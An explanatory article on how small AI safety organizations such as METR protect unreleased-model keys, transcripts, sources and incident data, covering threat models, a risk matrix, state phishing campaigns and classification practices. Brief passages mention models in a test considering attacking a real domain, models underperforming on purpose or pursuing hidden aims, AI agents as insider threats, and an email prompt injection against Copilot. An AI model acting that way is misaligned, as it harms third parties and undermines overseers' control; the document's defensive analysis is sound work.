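# Information security at small AI safety organizations that handle sensitive findings

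## What small AI safety organizations hold and why it is sensitive

Information security means preventing people from reading, altering or blocking access to information without permission. At most small nonprofits, the information worth protecting is payroll, donor records and email. A small AI safety organization has all of that and may also have a working login to an AI model that the public cannot yet use, or notes on what went wrong inside the company that built the model (the "developer"). Its work involves such material because outsiders cannot check much of what a developer claims about safety without seeing things the developer keeps from almost everyone else.

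### Three kinds of organization

A third-party evaluator is an organization, separate from the developer, that tests an AI model's capabilities, behavior or safeguards. The best-documented example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also names Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue their own aims, and Irregular, which tests models' hacking ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, says few organizations can do this work rigorously and securely.

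Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through its network while it produces an answer. Transluce, a nonprofit, does this research and also builds evaluations, so the categories overlap. Its co-founder Sarah Schwettmann built an early large-scale system in which AI agents do interpretability work, and its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, previously led the US government's center for AI standards.

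Policy groups work on rules and agreements. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, does technical research for AI governance. One of its researchers, Aaron Scher, focuses on how countries could verify that others are keeping an international agreement on AI. A group like this is more likely to hold other people's drafts and information shared in confidence than an unreleased model, which it may never handle.

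METR's size is the easiest to track. It had about 25 people in spring 2025, when it advertised for an operations lead, and 30 in April 2026, according to a New York Times profile that The Star ran as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). By November 2026 its staff page named 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff. Its office is in a coworking space shared with other AI safety groups. In September 2026 METR was still recruiting a head for a dedicated security team, to take over duties then spread across several teams.

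### Basic ideas of information security

Security specialists usually divide information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when a stranger reads an unreleased model's outputs. Integrity fails when someone alters data without permission. A changed score could make a dangerous model look safe, and a reader of the published result would have no way to tell. Availability fails when the rightful users cannot get at what they need. These goals can conflict. When hackers targeted its systems in May 2026, METR temporarily gave up availability to protect confidentiality. It turned off nearly all its public-facing services, and its own staff's access to sensitive data, until it understood the attack (METR, 2026).

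A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, a hardware key or an API key. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a model over the internet and bills the use to the key's owner. Anyone who copies the string can use it, and the owner won't find anything missing.

Phishing means tricking a person into giving up a credential, often with a message that leads to a fake login page. An insider threat comes from someone with legitimate access who abuses it or is careless with it. At an evaluator, the insider may also be an AI system. In its job notice *Chief Information Security Officer*, METR says it expects growing pressure from outsiders and from "internal agents", meaning AI systems.

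Two rules limit the damage from all of these. Least privilege limits each account, whether a person's or a program's, to the access its task needs. For example, a program that adds up computing costs should be able to read the usage figures and nothing else. Need-to-know restricts information to people whose work requires it, and it also covers conversation, so a researcher who is not testing a certain unreleased model should not learn from a colleague at lunch that it exists. Hurel and colleagues include both rules among the principles for evaluators' access, along with time limits and data minimization, which means not collecting or keeping data that the task does not require.

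### What they hold, and whom a leak would harm

Small AI safety organizations hold credentials that give access to much of their other sensitive material. An evaluator with pre-release access to a model holds API keys for it. METR's job notice *Platform Engineer, Application Security* mentions early checkpoints of unreleased models (versions saved partway through training) running on METR's infrastructure. Some keys give access to a reduced-safeguard model, which has some refusals or misuse filters removed so that testers can measure what it can do. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Claude models that were deliberately run without cyber safeguards in an outside evaluator's test environment.

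A stolen key to an ordinary public model mostly harms whoever pays the bill, but a stolen key to a model with reduced safeguards gives the thief a capable assistant for attacking other people, who may have no connection to the evaluator or developer. METR accordingly ranks keys for public models below keys for unreleased or unsafeguarded ones.

A transcript records the prompts used in a test and what the model wrote or did in response. Many are mundane. A record of a model failing to fix a harmless bug would hurt nobody, unless it revealed that the model existed. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that detailed transcripts can contain information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Leaking that information endangers the public. Some transcripts also include the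 model's hidden chain of thought, which is written reasoning that the developer does not show to ordinary users. Leaking it mainly harms the developer, since a competitor could use the reasoning to train its own model.

Dangerous-capability results describe how far a model can help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An early leak harms the developer commercially. Results that include the method used to draw out the capability are also an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, because they may help an attacker. Unreleased test questions are sensitive because once they leak into training data, later models can score well from memory, and the scores mislead everyone who relies on them. METR nonetheless shares its tasks fairly widely among its staff and eventually publishes many of them.

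Small AI safety organizations may also hold information about companies' architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR puts this information in its most sensitive class. A leaked release date mostly hurts the developer, because rivals can plan around it. A leaked incident also embarrasses the developer, but it may harm the public too by making companies less willing to tell evaluators about later incidents. METR also warns its staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to something, because a listener can work out by elimination what they do have access to.

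A small organization can hold confidential information from several competing developers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the organization had access in early 2026 to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them and about incidents that companies had reported privately. A successful theft from METR would have exposed secrets of all four competitors. Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

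Embargoed drafts are documents that an author shares before publication on condition that readers keep them confidential. A leak harms the author, and it can also mislead the public if the draft contains mistakes that the final version corrects.

Line for line, the identities of sources may be the most sensitive information a small AI safety organization holds. According to METR's *Privacy Notice*, METR sometimes collects reports of AI incidents through voluntary forms, typically Google Forms or Airtable, and the form provider stores the answers. If a report came from an employee of an AI company, that person could be fired or sued if it leaked. Even a policy group with no model access can hold a source's name, and that name may well be in an ordinary email inbox.

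### Commercial secrets and public-safety secrets

Some of these secrets protect a company's business, and others protect the public. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers, lets them redact their transparency documents for either purpose. The law firm ZwillGen lists the permitted grounds as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

A developer is free to disclose its own commercial secrets, such as a release date, but no one's consent would make it safe to publish a public-safety secret such as a working recipe for a pathogen. People outside the company may have good reason to want a commercial secret disclosed, for instance when it concerns an AI agent that escaped its controls. They would want a public-safety secret kept if disclosing it really would endanger the public.

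The reasons given for redacting information are not always exact. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined how Anthropic had redacted its assessment of the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might act against its developer's intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for "public safety reasons". METR, which saw the full text, found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and thought that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have published some information in one passage with little downside.

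That is mild evidence that commercial redactions can be harmless, but it covers only one document, and the same review contains a less reassuring example. METR had objected that Anthropic needed to explain why the new model refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained privately, so readers of the review learn that a good explanation exists but not what it is.

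A flaw in a safety filter can be sensitive both because it endangers the public and because it embarrasses the developer. Until the developer repairs it, anyone who learns of the flaw can use it to get dangerous help from the model. After the repair, the public-safety reason for silence weakens, and the remaining reason may be mostly embarrassment. It therefore matters who decides which reason applies. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices under an arrangement the company announced in October 2026, with access close to that of its own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require redactions in categories set beforehand and decides what falls within them.

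### Access levels AL1 to AL3

How much an evaluator holds depends on how much a developer lets it see. Charnock and colleagues sort evaluator access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before. They wanted to make the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI more concrete, since it calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Example of work |
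|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: querying only | Questions and answers before release; versions without refusal training; chains of thought; filters on or off | System prompt; topics excluded from training; how the safety filters work | Give hacking tasks to a version that does not refuse, and read its reasoning to see where it gets stuck |
| AL2: partial view of internals | Further training on the evaluator's own data; probabilities behind each word of output | Settings for tools and for running the model; detailed methods of the developer's own tests | Train the model on examples of a dangerous task, to find ability that prompting missed |
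| AL3: full view of internals | All activations and gradients (the signals that steer training); direct access to the filters | Breakdown of training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds | Search the activations for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose |

Testers get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and more at AL3. In practice, however, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

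For commercial secrets, the risk rises roughly in order from AL1 to AL3. The probabilities available at AL2 can let an evaluator work out details of a model's architecture, and AL3 might in principle let one reconstruct some of its parameters, although developers can reduce that risk by keeping the model on their own servers. For public-safety secrets, the danger is already present at AL1, because an evaluator can use a model that does not refuse and can switch off its filters, which is most of what a criminal would want. AL2 and AL3 add to this danger.

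The top level of access matters most to interpretability groups because they study activations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried such access on a closed model, one whose parameters the developer keeps private. Outside researchers had done such work on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. An interpretability group that studies only open models may therefore have little to protect beyond its own unpublished findings.

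### How much the groups have disclosed

METR has described its security in unusual detail, publishing an account of its controls in February 2026 and a report on two attacks in August. Transluce and MIRI's governance team appear to have published nothing comparable. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which a made-up company name turned out to match a real web domain and some models considered attacking it. It covers how Irregular contains the models it tests, with little about how the firm protects what developers give it.

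Broader studies do not fill the gap. In a Google-supported project, Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, but they did not set out to inspect evaluators' systems. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to demonstrate "security readiness" before they receive privileged access, but it describes that readiness in general terms, such as strict data handling and robust access controls.

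METR's account is self-reported. METR has a SOC 2 Type I report, for which an auditor examines the design of an organization's controls at a single date. A Type II report would test how the controls worked over a period. Before publishing its account of the attacks, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response. The other groups' silence is hard to interpret, because a group may have few controls or may prefer not to describe them to an attacker.

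## Who might take or leak the information, and by what routes

A threat model is a short description of one way things could go wrong. It names an asset (the thing worth protecting), an actor who might take or release it, a route by which the actor could reach it, and the consequence. In a policy group's threat model, a foreign intelligence service (the actor) might use a fake login page (the route) to open an inbox containing the name of a source at an AI company (the asset), and then pressure that source (the consequence). For an evaluator, the asset might be an API key for an unreleased model, and the actor a criminal who wants to use the model without paying.

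Who the attacker is usually affects what they want and how they try to get it. A criminal looking for free use of a model will take any working key and won't care about the source's name. An intelligence service might want both, and it can spend weeks sending friendly emails before it tries to get them.

### Attacks, accidents and insiders

In a deliberate attack, an outsider tries to get the information. In an accidental exposure, someone releases it by mistake, for example by leaving a folder open to the internet or sending a transcript to the wrong address. In an insider disclosure, a person with legitimate access knowingly shares the information without permission. The motive may be money or conscience, as when an employee thinks the public ought to know about an incident. Each route needs different defenses, since a hardware key that stops a phisher won't stop an employee who logs in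 as usual and copies a file.

Real cases often combine an accident with an attack. METR lost an API key in March 2026 because a researcher's app was accidentally left open to the internet and a thief found it.

Sham recruiters are outside attackers who rely on insiders to disclose information. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) described a network of supposed consulting and recruiting firms with more than 100 suspicious web domains, and called the approach familiar for Chinese intelligence. An analyst who writes a paid memo for such a firm discloses information willingly but is wrong about who will read it. According to FDD, OpenAI found that people connected with one outfit, Nimbus Hub, had used ChatGPT to work out how to write personalized, flattering messages quickly.

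Hurel and colleagues use slightly different categories. They group malicious insiders with outside attackers and add a category for models that misbehave on their own, which they mostly leave aside.

### The RUSI taskforce's risk categories

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense think tank in London, which published it in May 2026. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and the participants included staff of AI developers and of evaluators. Both groups have an interest in how risky outside access looks, though those interests may conflict.

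The taskforce settled on seven categories of risk, each with an example.

| Category | What happens | Example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the parameters or by training another model on the outputs | OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models by querying them on a large scale |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | A former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about AI data centers |
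| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for instance by poisoning its training data | WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals built on an open model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards without altering the model | A flaw that let hidden instructions in an email make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data |
| Accidental exposure | A human or technical error reveals sensitive material | Meta's LLaMA model, which turned up on a public file-sharing network in 2023 |
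| Credential compromise | Someone gets in with another person's credential | Thieves who took login tokens from a Salesloft chatbot and used them to copy Salesforce customers' data |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the authorized period, and someone exploits it | A folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to anyone |

The report also has a heading for weaponization, the use of a model to do real harm. Hurel and colleagues treat it as a possible result of the other risks.

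The examples come from across the AI and software industries, and none is a break-in at an evaluator. The closest is the leak of LLaMA, which Meta had sent to approved outside researchers. Some examples fit their category poorly. The report is about closed models, but WormGPT's maker started from a model that anyone could download. The contractor's folder was misconfigured, and there is no evidence that anyone misused it, so it fits better under accidental exposure. Moving it there leaves access persistence without a real case. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. The list is therefore better evidence of what specialists worry about than of what has happened.

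### How the matrix rates each kind of access

The taskforce then made a matrix of the risks and the kinds of access an evaluator might have. Its eight columns are the seven risks and weaponization. Its eight rows are querying the model, reading its internals, changing its internals, configuration, training data, evaluation data and results, the tools and environment around the model, and the computing infrastructure. The report's summary refers to only six kinds of access, and a later chapter refers to seven.

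A HIGH rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. MED means the access helps meaningfully but is not the main mechanism. LOW means it contributes only slightly or indirectly. The ratings describe how useful a kind of access is to an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage a successful one would do, so adding them up into a total would be a mistake. Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on research, public incidents and the experts' opinions, and call them indicative and open to change.

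Two rows matter most to small evaluators, because they cover the access that nearly all of them have.

| Risk | Querying the model | Evaluation data and results |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | MED | Not applicable |
| Capability reconstruction | LOW | MED |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | LOW |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | HIGH | MED |
| Weaponization | MED | LOW |
| Accidental exposure | LOW | HIGH |
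| Credential compromise | MED | MED |
| Access persistence | MED | Not applicable |

Querying is rated HIGH for safety bypass because attackers find ways around safeguards by trying prompts and seeing which ones the model refuses. An attacker who cannot send prompts has very little evidence of what would work.

The matrix's MED rating for theft through querying refers to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation produces an imitation, while someone who can read the model's internals may be able to take the parameters and have an exact copy, a risk the matrix rates HIGH. The MED rating is debatable because distillation requires the model's outputs, so querying looks like the primary mechanism for this sort of theft by the taskforce's own definition. The rating makes more sense as an average over all the ways of stealing a model.

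In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese AI firms of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, includes a model's reasoning among the things that distillers try to capture. An evaluator's key would be more useful to them than an ordinary customer's if it gave access to an unreleased model or showed the hidden chain of thought.

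Evaluation data is rated HIGH for accidental exposure. Researchers copy result files and transcripts, discuss them and publish parts of them in reports, so they have many chances to release the wrong part. The MED rating for credential compromise covers logins to the systems that store the results, though a thief might not need a login if somebody has already left the files exposed. Leaked results can also help with other attacks, since they may describe weaknesses in a model's safeguards. The LOW rating for model manipulation is harder to interpret because its explanation repeats the one for capability reconstruction.

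Hurel and colleagues consider these two rows the least risky overall, and the ability to change a model's internals the most risky. That is mildly reassuring for an evaluator that only asks a model questions and stores the answers. It is less reassuring if the model has reduced safeguards. The matrix does not separate out that case, because it has a single row for all querying.

### Stolen credentials and access that nobody closed

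Compromised credentials and access that persists make the other risks worse, whatever kind of access an evaluator has. Someone who steals a credential can do anything its owner could. Query access alone lets the thief look for ways around the model's safeguards or copy its outputs. If the owner could change the model's parameters, the thief can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that a chosen trigger sets off. The developer's defenses help less than usual because the thief looks like a known user.

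A thief may be able to go through an evaluator's supplier instead of attacking the evaluator. In May 2026 intruders got into cloud accounts of Braintrust, a company whose monitoring tools stored its customers' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Hacklido, a security site, reports that Braintrust detected the breach on May 4 and notified customers the next day. It told them to replace their keys. Secure Blink pointed out that anyone who had copied the keys could use the models as a recognized customer without breaking into an AI company.

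Leaving an evaluator's access open after testing ends gives a thief more time to exploit it. Suppose an evaluator tests a model for two weeks and nobody cancels the key. An intruder who gets into the evaluator's systems five months later can still use it, and because the evaluator no longer does, its staff have little reason to check the key's activity. Distillation in particular takes a great many queries, which a thief could spread over months.

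The ratings in the matrix are not fully consistent with this reasoning. Three of the eight rows, including the one for evaluation data, have no rating for access persistence, although a former contractor who can still open the transcript archive is an obvious risk. The row for the tools and environment around a model has no rating for credential compromise, even though Hurel and colleagues list login tokens as part of that access elsewhere in the report. These look like drafting gaps, and an organization that uses the matrix should fill them in.

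### Who has targeted AI and policy researchers

The campaign closest to this field came from a group that the security company Proofpoint calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes several attempts by the group in July 2026 to steal logins from AI policy specialists. In its emails, the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. In February, it had posed as a senior Anthropic employee to approach a think-tank analyst who worked on AI policy.

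The attackers' first message invited the target to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" that did not exist, or to help with a Senate report on AI export controls. Only people who replied got a link, which led to a fake login page for Microsoft's OneDrive. The page passed everything the victim typed to Microsoft in real time (Mascellino, 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*). Microsoft accepted the login because the password and one-time code were both genuine. The attackers then kept the session cookie, a piece of data that shows a website that the user has already logged in. They also ticked "Keep me signed in" automatically to make the stolen session last longer.

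Proofpoint saw fewer than ten targets at a handful of organizations. It judged that the group had "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Reuters found one of the targets, Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a technology policy center at the University of Pennsylvania. According to The Express Tribune's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, Engler thought the email seemed slightly off, asked others in the field and realized the sender was an impostor. The attack on him failed, but the published accounts do not show whether the group got into anyone else's mailbox. China has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

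Another Chinese group, TA415, targeted US think tanks, academics and government bodies in July and August 2025. US prosecutors indicted some of its members in 2020. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* describes emails in which the group posed as John Moolenaar, chair of a House committee on competition with China, and asked for comments on draft sanctions legislation. The emails typically linked to an archive on a cloud storage service. Opening a file in the archive started a script that copied information about the computer, listed the contents of the user's folders and opened a remote connection through Microsoft's programming tool VS Code. The connection was less likely to attract attention because the tool is legitimate. Proofpoint thinks the group mainly wanted to know where US-China economic relations were heading. It does not report what, if anything, the group obtained.

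North Korean hackers have used similar bait. According to the FBI's *North Korean Kimsuky Actors Leverage Malicious QR Codes in Spearphishing Campaigns* (2026), the state-sponsored group Kimsuky has sent malicious QR codes to think tanks and universities. In one example from Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Warns of North Korean QR Phishing Campaigns*, a think tank's leader received a request in May 2025 for views on the Korean peninsula, with a QR code that supposedly led to a questionnaire. The targets worked on foreign policy, so this case shows only that states consider think tanks worth targeting, and is little evidence about AI organizations.

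Researchers at Cisco Talos were investigating phishing of academics, think tanks and civil society groups in Taiwan in March 2026 when they came across a wider hacking campaign. Greig (2026), in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, reports that they found about 350 compromised devices across eight Asian countries. But the confirmed or probable victims Greig describes were government and security bodies, and it is unclear whether any of the Taiwanese think tanks lost data.

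In an earlier case, in May 2024, a Chinese-speaking group sent malware to fewer than ten AI specialists connected with a single leading US AI organization, which Proofpoint did not name, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). Both that campaign and TA419's were tiny compared with ordinary phishing, which suggests that the attackers chose each recipient individually.

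Less is documented about criminals. The hackers who probed METR's systems in May 2026 appeared to want money and may have been after access to frontier models, but METR believes they got no sensitive information. The thief in March stole a key for public models and used it heavily.

Most of this evidence is about attempts. Proofpoint sells email security, so it is well placed to see hostile messages but less able to learn what happened after someone clicked. Victims have little reason to announce a loss, and some will not have noticed it.

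### Are small groups the weakest link?

Spies who want an AI company's secrets would target its evaluator instead of the company only if the evaluator holds those secrets, it is easier to break into than the company, and spies choose their targets based on that difference.

An evaluator's value to a thief depends on which secrets it holds. METR has held secrets of four competing developers, and a thief would have to break into all four to collect the same set elsewhere. But small groups seldom hold the parameters of a closed model, which are the most valuable target. Stolen parameters cannot be revoked, whereas a stolen API key gives access to the model only until someone cancels it.

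There is better evidence that small groups have fewer defenders. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. METR was still looking for someone to run a dedicated security team in September 2026. But a group of 30 people also has far fewer employees to trick and suppliers to watch than a large company, so spending less on security doesn't necessarily make it less safe. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by evaluators unlikely, but they are arguing for more access and offer no figures on breaches.

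It is unclear whether attackers prefer small groups. TA419, a capable state group, has spent time on individual policy analysts, but it seems to have wanted their knowledge of policy, and nothing public suggests that it was using them to get into AI companies. Spies also target the companies directly. Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, which found that foreign spies were targeting the leading AI firms more often and more aggressively. The suspects included China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies were not keeping up with China's efforts to steal technology.

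AI may be giving attackers less reason to be selective about their targets. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) argued that attackers who use AI can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. The attackers who targeted METR in May relied heavily on AI agents to search for flaws. Small groups used to have some protection because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled hacker's time, and that protection shrinks as attacks take less of that time.

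The known leaks, however, mostly come from large companies and the firms around them. If the charges against the former Google employee are right, an insider took information from one of the best-defended companies in the world. The open folder belonged to an Anthropic contractor, and the stolen Salesforce data got out through a supplier's chatbot. Meta was partly responsible for the LLaMA leak because it chose to send out the model without adequate protection, but if one of the approved researchers posted it, the leak itself happened outside the company.

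These cases cannot show which kind of organization leaks more, because large companies have more secrets and more staff, and prosecutors and journalists watch them more closely. The lack of a known serious leak from an evaluator could be due to good security, luck or leaks that nobody disclosed.

A break-in at an evaluator exposes only what the evaluator has, so it is also misleading to call the evaluator the "weakest link", which implies that one failure exposes everything. Model parameters and training code seem more likely to leak from the companies and their contractors. But the small group may be the only place where a thief could find the name of a confidential source, or a file of private incidents from several competing developers.

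## Sorting information by sensitivity and limiting who sees it

An organization that holds several competitors' secrets has to protect them from thieves and decide which of its own staff should know them. Classification is the usual way to decide. A classification rule sets who may see each kind of information, where they may store it and how they may discuss it. For example, an evaluator might let only the four people testing an unreleased model open its transcripts, require that the transcripts stay on the testing platform, and forbid anyone to say the model's name aloud.

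A sensitivity label needs a rule about where the document may go. Without one, each reader of a document marked "confidential" will guess, and eventually one of them will attach it to an email. Open Energy Transition, a small organization outside AI, bases its rules for sending information on its labels. Its staff may send public and internal information through company email or Google Drive, but must use more secure channels, such as encrypted ones, for confidential information.

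### METR's two schemes

In February 2026 METR described six confidentiality levels, which run from public to "internally siloed". It has not published the names of the levels in between. The levels cover model access, relationships with AI companies, policy work and funding, among other things. Information at the restricted end includes what an unreleased model can do, when METR is testing it and which company made it. Only the researchers directly involved may know these things.

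In August, in its report on the year's two attacks, METR used four categories of company data instead.

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that METR has made public | None listed |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | API keys for public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or any that include hidden chain of thought | API keys for unreleased models, for models without their usual safeguards, or for hidden chain of thought |
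| Highly sensitive information | Companies' architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | None listed |

METR keeps the material in the bottom two rows behind information barriers, which are technical or organizational separations that keep one team's confidential material from others in the same organization. It tries not to slow down researchers who work only with material in the top two rows.

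The six levels seem mainly to indicate audience, since staff see them as labels showing who may read a document or join a conversation. The four categories are closer to a list of what a thief could take, and they put credentials next to the data those credentials unlock. METR has not published a table matching the two schemes, and some items fit only one of them. For example, a note about a funder fits within the six levels but has no obvious place in the four categories.

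Using two scales isn't unusual. The labels in Mozilla's *Security/Data Classification* show staff who a file is for, but not what type of content it has. GitLab's *Confidentiality levels* sorts information by audience and refers staff to a separate data classification standard for anything it doesn't list.

An older METR scheme shows how sorting by type of document can misclassify sensitive information. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) divides data into public, internal, company and collaborator data. Collaborator data includes sensitive information from research and policy partners, and even the existence of an unreleased model. But the scheme lists correspondence as an example of internal data, one step above public, and an email from a policy partner may contain one of the most sensitive facts METR has. Whoever files that email has to classify it by its contents.

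### Borderline models and changing labels

Most of the hard cases are models that are neither open to everyone nor secret. METR says in a footnote that its four categories are simplified and that finer gradations are increasingly important. Some models are available only to customers with verified identities, some have usage restrictions, and some run with special settings for METR.

METR counts an otherwise public model with zero data retention (the developer does not store prompts or answers) as generic access. It counts a model as sensitive if its safeguards are disabled or a government restricts access to it.

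These choices make sense if the test is whether a thief would get something that an ordinary customer can't. Zero data retention doesn't make a model more dangerous, although it might make the thief harder to catch because the developer would have fewer records of how the stolen key was used. By the same test, a model available only to identified customers belongs in the sensitive category, since the thief would bypass the identity check. METR mentions such models in a footnote but doesn't assign them to a category.

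A file's correct category can also change suddenly. When a developer releases a model, ordinary transcripts from the final version become much less sensitive, but keys to a version without safeguards and transcripts that include hidden chain of thought stay sensitive. Someone has to sort the files again, and staff need a default category to use until then.

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) is one of the few published policies from a small AI safety organization that set a default level of secrecy. The company wrote it for research that might speed up AI development. The policy has three levels. Secret information goes only to people on a written list, private information to a loosely defined group, and public information to anyone. Any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities starts as secret. Every project member and a coordinator who knows all the company's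 secrets must agree before it becomes private. Before it is published, the members must agree again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve.

Conjecture also told its staff to use the private level sparingly, because they could not keep track of who belonged to a loosely defined group. That is a reason for a very small organization to have fewer levels than METR's six, since more levels let a group share more only if people can remember what each one allows.

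### How METR keeps a test inside one team

If a developer offers METR early access to a model, METR generates an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". From then on, staff use the codename in every conversation and document, and refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab".

METR staff use a model's codename even when both speakers know which model they mean. This keeps the model's identity from people who overhear them in METR's shared office or someone who gets into the chat later. It also means staff don't have to judge each time whether the real name is safe to use.

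A codename is weak protection against someone who already knows a good deal. If a visitor hears that playful-panda arrived in March and testing ended in April, and a company releases a model in May, the visitor can make a decent guess that playful-panda was that model.

METR's testing agents are public, and its core team can read the software that analyzes the results. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of both, called a fork, that only the people working on that evaluation can open. Otherwise, a settings file or a comment about a bug fix might reveal to the rest of the staff whose model their colleagues were testing.

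At METR, only researchers assigned to a model can prompt it or read its answers. Its platform enforces this by showing researchers only the transcripts from models they are authorized to use. This is probably METR's most reliable practice, since it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or discretion.

Elsewhere, the six levels appear as prefixes on Slack channels, documents and other material. Researchers can tell from a channel's name whether a result belongs there. METR manages channel membership centrally, and its staff can't share a document outside the organization without explicitly marking it first.

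Software can't stop people from talking, so METR trains new staff one-to-one to respond to sensitive questions, using live mock questioning in realistic settings. For example, a friend at a party might ask why everyone at METR is so busy this month. The confidentiality policy provides standard answers and lists easy ways to slip up, such as calendar entries that appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. It also warns about thin walls and about forecasting on public prediction markets, where a forecast can reveal inside knowledge even if the forecaster never explains it.

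METR keeps a log of lapses and near misses, and reviews what happened when someone slips. Staff can flag possible lapses in a Slack channel, and METR makes a point of praising people who handle confidential material carefully. A log like this works only if people report their own mistakes. Conjecture's policy tried to encourage this by treating mistakes differently from deliberate leaks. A deliberate leak meant immediate dismissal, even for senior leaders, while someone who raised a concern in good faith would keep their job unless the leak was particularly egregious.

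METR hasn't published how many slips its log contains, so outsiders can't judge how well these habits work. The log would also interest a spy, because it lists information that may already have leaked.

METR designed these measures mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through its systems. They also limit what a dishonest employee can take, since most employees never see most of the secrets. But they don't stop a dishonest member of the playful-panda team from leaking what that team knows.

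### Leakage by exclusion

Leakage by exclusion happens when a listener can work out a secret from what a person denies or declines to discuss. Suppose a journalist knows that METR is testing an unreleased model from one of four companies and thinks each is equally likely. If someone at METR truthfully says that it isn't the first company, the chance for each of the others rises from 25% to 33%. After three truthful denials, the journalist knows which company it is without anyone having confirmed it.

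Refusing to answer can also reveal a secret. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a group has access to a certain model. The group always says "no comment" when it has access, but only 10% of the time when it doesn't, since it usually just says it has no access.

Suppose there are 100 groups like this. The 20 with access all say "no comment". Of the 80 without access, eight say "no comment" and 72 say "no". Since 20 of the 28 groups that say "no comment" have access, hearing that answer raises the listener's estimate that a group has access from 20% to about 71%.

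In general, if *p* is the listener's first estimate and *q* is how often a group without access says "no comment", the new estimate is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). With *p* at 20%, the new estimates are as follows.

| How often a group without access says "no comment" | Listener's estimate after hearing it |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 10% of the time | 71% |
| 50% of the time | 33% |
| 75% of the time | 25% |
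| Always | 20% |

When people are asked whether they have access to a model, their answers reveal nothing only if everyone gives the same one. Each "no" from someone without access makes a later "no comment" stronger evidence that the speaker has it. A uniform answer is hard to maintain because most of the people who have to decline have nothing to hide. A researcher without access will feel silly refusing to say so, and a simple "no" seems friendlier.

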